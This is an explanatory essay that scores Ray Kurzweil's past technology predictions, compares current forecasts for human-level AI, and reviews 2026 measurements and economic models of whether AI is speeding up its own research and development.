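### A score of 86 per cent, or 42

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (he expected them to come true within the next year or two), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total, a figure that his business partner Peter Diamandis still uses in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (2026). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had earlier counted only 108 predictions in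 the book that he assessed and put 102 of them, or 94 per cent, in those two groups.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sought a more independent check in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order. One rated all 172, and the nine made 531 ratings in total. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave lower scores, but these deserve less weight because that group's exercise was not randomised.

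In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. He told them to ignore the effects of the pandemic. The shares in the last row of the table come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to slightly over 100 per cent because of rounding.

| Who scored the predictions | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
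|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

It is hard to say whether 42 per cent is good, because nobody asked other well-informed people in 1999 to rate the same statements. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called it impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Dan Luu, a programmer who scored several futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Luu used his own standards, so his 3 per cent is not directly comparable with Armstrong's 42.

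### Existing, common or typical

Kurzweil allowed for predictions that were a year or two late, but so did Armstrong's volunteers, who counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. The allowance therefore doesn't explain the gap between his score and theirs. Partial credit doesn't explain it either, because counting every "weakly false" rating as a success would raise the nine volunteers' score only to 57 per cent.

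Most of the gap seems to come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. In his review, he marks this as correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argues, fairly, that a music player or a phone is a personal computer even if it isn't sold as one. But a computer in a jacket pocket is not embedded in the jacket, and few people in 2009 wore rings or earrings with computers in them.

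Other disputes are about how widespread a technology had to be. Kurzweil predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. Some military units had them, and he had not said they would be common, so he was right. He also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. The first popular translation apps appeared during 2009, and he points out that "commonly" doesn't mean everywhere, so this prediction could be judged right or wrong. His claim that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies is weaker. He gets close to a dozen by including the printer and other equipment on a person's desk, and he expects to pass a dozen soon by counting each core of a multicore chip as a separate computer.

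A forecaster's score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong treated this as two statements and found the first false and the second true, though the second was hardly a forecast. Some predictions also depend on others. If a technology fails, a scorer who counts it and three of its uses separately finds four errors, while a scorer who groups them together finds one.

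A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that the volunteers might not have known which products were on sale. One could test this by showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to rate the statements again. Even so, the volunteers' score is probably more accurate than Kurzweil's, because they had no reputation at stake and he was interpreting his own ambiguous wording.

### Which forecasts did best

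Nobody has published scores by subject, so comparisons between subjects have to rely on examples. Kurzweil's best forecasts concern what computers can do in a narrow field. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He expected people to use speech recognition and machine translation in everyday life by 2019. Both became good enough for that only a few years before 2019, and the methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect it.

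Kurzweil's forecasts of computing speed were good at first. He predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second in 2009. The fastest machine that year reached about 1.8 quadrillion, but IBM's Sequoia came close to the target in 2012, so his forecast was about three years early. His forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2023 missed by more, as graphics card prices showed.

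Kurzweil did worse on the form that hardware would take. Computers did not switch to carbon nanotubes by 2019, and virtual reality did not become a normal way to meet people. The 34 volunteers were unanimous on just five statements, which they rated false. All five were about virtual contact so realistic that people would use it for phone calls, medical examinations and sex.

Kurzweil's forecasts about the adoption of technology had mixed results. His prediction that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009 was a clear hit. He cites figures showing that laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million.

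Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 that accelerating returns would produce "continued economic expansion" was clearly wrong, as the United States was then in its worst recession since the 1930s. The New Atlantis highlights this forecast in discussing a review by Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, which found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. This failure counts for more than most because Kurzweil derived the forecast explicitly from his law.

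He also expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019. In the United States it was 78.8 years, up from 76.7 in 1999. He has since argued that the law applies only to information technologies, so failures in other fields would not count against it, but in the same 2010 review he wrote that medicine had become an information technology. He now forecasts "longevity escape velocity" by around 2032, according to *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements. By this he means that each year of medical progress will add at least a year to the remaining life expectancy of people who look after their health. He puts the present gain at up to four months a year. Average life expectancy in the United States rose by little more than one month a year between 1999 and 2019.

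In these examples, forecasts of narrow performance did better than forecasts of medicine or the economy, with hardware in between. The two statements that the volunteers rated most accurate for 2019 fall outside these groups. They were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. Neither follows from exponential growth in computing, so Kurzweil's overall score partly measures his general judgement.

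Some readers think Kurzweil is mostly right but too early. Armstrong suggests scoring the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case they were ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected. The scores will probably rise regardless, since many of the predictions will stay true once they come true.

### The dates for superhuman AI

Yudkowsky's date of 2021 has also passed. He chose it as his estimate of when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain and could take over the research. The fastest supercomputer of 2021, Japan's Fugaku, performed about 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, 44 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. The hardware was available by that measure, but no AI could do a human researcher's job, and the halving series never began.

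Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Computers now outperform people at many specific tasks, but there is no agreement that any of them is superhuman in general, so Vinge's forecast is unresolved, with about four years left.

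In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) makes a joke similar to Platt's, that superhuman AI is 20 years away, like fusion power. The joke applies to forecasters who keep moving their dates, but Kurzweil hasn't moved his. His 2029 date was thirty years away in 1999 and is now three years away. His date for the singularity, 2045, was forty years away when he published it in 2005 and is now nineteen years away.

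Kurzweil originally forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet a total of $20,000 on whether this would happen. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires a harder test, because each judge interviews every candidate for two hours.

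In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, though he saw no reason to change the date. He has since held to 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a broader and harder goal. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on Diamandis's podcast as saying that people won't be convinced in 2026, but perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the same conversation, says he defines AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them.

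The forecast for 2045 has become less clear. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that by 2045 people would have merged with AI and their intelligence would "expand a millionfold". The Lifeboat Foundation's summary gives a thousandfold increase. The first figure measures something different from the other two, which themselves differ by about ten doublings, or ten years of progress if intelligence doubled annually. The forecast seems hard to score because Kurzweil has no unit of intelligence.

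### Current expert forecasts

Other forecasters disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers gave a combined date of 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement.

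The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table compares their answers with the community forecasts on the website Metaculus in July 2026.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI has expertise in thousands of fields and combines it | by 2029 |
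| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers questions in many subjects, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
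| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | Same as for the superforecasters | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Kurzweil's date is close to the Metaculus forecasts and about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's. His definition is looser than the panel's, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation and rates AI by the one it does worst. The experts may also be too cautious, since the institute has reported that recent test results suggest they substantially underestimate progress.

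### What a correct date would prove

A prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because the pandemic closed schools.

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve a lot of credit for predicting it in 1999, when few experts agreed with him. Its arrival would be weaker evidence for his law, because developers have made up for slow gains in price-performance largely by spending more on training. Growing budgets are part of his law, but an investment boom could produce AGI in the same year without computing improving at an accelerating rate. Vinge's window and the Metaculus forecasts also allow for 2029, and neither depends on a law that covers all of evolution.

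In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He argues that in that case he would lose the bet with Kapor but his vision would still be essentially correct. Four years is a small error for a thirty-year forecast, but it is longer than the gap between the dates that his formula and a fixed doubling time of 1.2 years gave for a brain's worth of computing, 2023 and 2026. With a four-year allowance, a correct date could not show which kind of growth had produced it.

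A missed AGI forecast would not refute the law either, because Kurzweil's equations have no term for software. Computing could follow them exactly and AGI could still take decades longer than forecast.

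## Measurements of AI speeding up its own development

AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models, so researchers can look for this feedback loop directly instead of waiting to see whether forecasts come true. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what counts. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, notes that some use the term for any feedback from better models to better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research done without humans. The loop already exists in the broadest sense, but the measurements needed to tell whether it exists in either of the stricter senses are still rough.

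### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software and AI research. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

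In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The table shows how the trend depends on the starting year and on the tasks. (For the first row, METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023.)

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
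|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

Steady exponential growth would give about the same doubling time in every row. The doubling times in the later rows are shorter on both sets of tasks, so the horizon's growth probably sped up. But the size of the speed-up is uncertain, because changing the tasks raised the estimated growth since 2024 from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

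The measurement is least reliable for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from under three hours to over twelve, a range equal to about six months of progress at the fastest rate in the table. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

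More recent figures are closer to the middle row. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results file on his website, reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, using data to April 2026. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 article by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives roughly four months.

METR can't currently extend the trend much further. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models can do nearly all of these tasks, so their measured horizons depend on the few they fail.

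### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Researchers can then compare models that never took the same test, because other models and tests link them.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. The pace has been roughly steady since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year, while Epoch's trend line to September 2026 gives 14 points a year. The index therefore shows a single increase in pace rather than continually shrinking doubling times.

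AI doing AI research probably did not cause that change. At Anthropic, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, which was ten months after the break in the index. Models could have helped in other ways, such as by producing training data. A change in training method fits the timing better. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, and other companies soon followed.

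Growing inputs also go a long way towards explaining the current pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch's data to estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI. They assume that a tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, adds the same. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the gains should be:

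- from more compute, about 10 points a year
- from better algorithms, about 7 points a year

The total of 17 points is close to what Epoch observed, though the same calculation gives too high a figure for the years before 2024. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year, the total would be about 24 points. Epoch's data to September 2026 show no such jump. Slower growth in training compute could have hidden faster algorithmic progress, but this is hard to check because few companies have published their training compute since 2024.

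Anthropic saw something more like a jump in its own version of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company compared its models' rate of improvement before and after a chosen model. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is one model later, at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so it mostly measures the size of a single step. The steady rise in Epoch's index since then suggests that Mythos was one large step rather than the start of a faster trend.

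### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in AI research. By May 2026, Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The company counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the estimate conservative because its records have gaps and the remaining lines include automatically generated files, which people didn't write.

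In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the work would also never have been done without Claude. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

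Writing code is only part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index rates tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

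Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. It used AI to judge the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of doing so and the lack of a standard method. The rise is probably too large for judging errors to explain entirely, but nobody outside the company can check the 26 per cent figure using the published data.

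The index also doesn't measure speed, because the same published percentages are consistent with different speedups. Suppose they are shares of the time that people would have needed for the work. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also doubled the speed of the next 64 per cent, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

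OpenAI also said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

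Choosing what to investigate seems harder for AI than carrying out an investigation. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test suits AI because the goal is fixed and a model can try many changes, each scored by computer. Anthropic warns that the result does not translate into equally large savings in real training.

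To test judgement, Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

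*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports an independent test of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents received the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, but the results match Anthropic's finding that its models are better at running experiments than at choosing research directions.

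### How much faster the research goes

When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI, but believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

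*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the poll result. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that AI had the same effect as making every employee work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from shortly before Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things.

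| Measure | Compared with no AI, or with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Redwood Research's estimate for Anthropic's staff | 1.55 times |
| Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole, August 2026 | less than 2 times |

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as saying that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe it was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with a large gain in individual employees' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing AI models goes on researchers' pay. If research output depends on labour to the same degree, making everyone four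 times as productive multiplies total output by the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

METR has examined Anthropic's case more closely than other outsiders have. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also faulted the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

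Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. So even the best-informed assessment leaves the size of the speed-up open, and the public can't check how METR weighed the evidence.

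### Would the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without the speed-up feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that gets faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. This is the same threshold as a feedback exponent, r, above 1. They estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

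1. how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows
2. how much research effort a more capable model adds
3. how much capability a more efficient algorithm adds

If the product exceeds 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. The first quantity is estimated at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 15 points for each tenfold gain. For the product to reach 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15 per cent more productive, which makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient and adds roughly one more point.

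The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it has grown about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, but even if it is right, the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

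Feedback below the threshold still amplifies progress from other sources, such as more chips, but it dies away without them. At this strength, each point gained from outside the loop leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points.

The conclusion depends on inputs that nobody knows well. The next table keeps the other assumptions and uses different published estimates of algorithmic progress.

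| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | First quantity, return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But if labour accounts for a third of research output, a fourfold gain for staff raises research productivity by only about 3 per cent per point, which is not enough in any row. Redwood's estimate of a 1.55-fold gain would give about 1 per cent. These are averages since early 2025, and the latest models may be adding more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, though two of them call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note.

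The return to research, λ/β in the notation of the economic models, is also the best available guide to the feedback exponent r. Once AI does all the research, r exceeds 1 when λ/β does. The estimates in the table fall on both sides of 1, from 0.8 to 2.1, while the ratio for chips was about 5. Algorithms therefore look harder to improve than chips were, at least relative to how fast companies have added researchers and computing.

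The ratio may also be falling. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving much faster, each unit of effort is achieving less. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Results on test tasks can stay flat while research speeds up, but flat results would be surprising if the feedback loop were already strong.

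Even a ratio below 1 allows a large one-off acceleration. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum that sets the feedback strength at 0.7. In that model, the first year after AI takes over all AI research brings as much progress as 3.5 years at the old pace, without any additional computing. Progress jumps because the research workforce suddenly becomes much larger, then slows because of diminishing returns.

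### Loops that run through money

Better models also earn more money, which pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues, whose model gives the formula for r, worked out in 2026 how to combine several such loops and found that loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately can do so together. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops must add up to more than 1 to sustain an acceleration.

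They do not estimate the economic loops, but their figures allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI rose about 15 points, so revenue grew about 7 per cent per point. If better models caused all of that growth, and spending on training compute rose in proportion, the loop through training compute would have a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or nearly 0.5. Adding this to the 0.56 from the research loop would bring the total to just over 1.

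Both assumptions are generous. Revenue also grows because more customers discover existing models, and AI companies get much of their money from investors, whose expectations can change quickly. The research loop's 0.56 also relies on the fourfold figure. Slow factory construction and the size of the economy limit the loop too. Still, this part of the evidence comes closest to the economic loop in Kurzweil's law.

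### Does research have to wait for computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and other work, and the rest for the final training of models it released. If AI supplied a million extra researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

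How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing. Clever researchers can need less computing if they choose better experiments, run smaller ones or stop hopeless ones early. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can replace another easily and below 1 when it can't. In the next table, labour and computing matter equally at first, and computing stays fixed while labour increases.

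| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | no limit |

The rows differ little for a tenfold increase but enormously for a thousandfold one. AI has achieved less than a tenfold increase so far, so the present speed-up can't show whether a bottleneck lies ahead.

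In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. They used data on researchers' pay, staff numbers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies changed their mix of labour and computing as prices changed. In their first model, labour replaced computing easily. In their second, which allowed for experiments near the frontier needing more computing as models grow, the two were complements, and extra labour achieved little without extra computing. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models.

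Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were looking for them. If computing power were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

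A company could test this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. AI labour would make the experiment easier to run, since a company can change the number of agents on a project overnight.

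### The case that acceleration has begun

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude already does this work well, so its argument does not depend on AI becoming good at choosing research problems. If people only have to set directions, each can steer far more work than before.

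This is a strong reason to expect faster research, but it shows compounding only if the work left to people and chips doesn't end up taking most of the time. Review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude wrote code faster than engineers could review it. The company responded with an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. AI that speeds up its own development would get past bottlenecks by automating them in this way, but this reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

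*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that such friction will make progress look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect. It agrees that models will become central to AI development but argues that adding more agents and computing brings more repetition and waste. It also cites the complexity brake, which AI research has so far largely avoided.

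The loop could also speed up only some kinds of progress. AI is best at improving things that a computer can score, and some of those have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains of this kind to produce "growth spurts" that stop when further progress depends mainly on the parts AI can't improve. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. A narrow acceleration could raise scores on coding and mathematics while work that is harder to check improved at the old pace. It could spread to broad capabilities if a narrow system discovered, for example, a way for models to learn from far less data.

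Most forecasters who have considered a strong acceleration give it a substantial but less than even chance. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. But in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.
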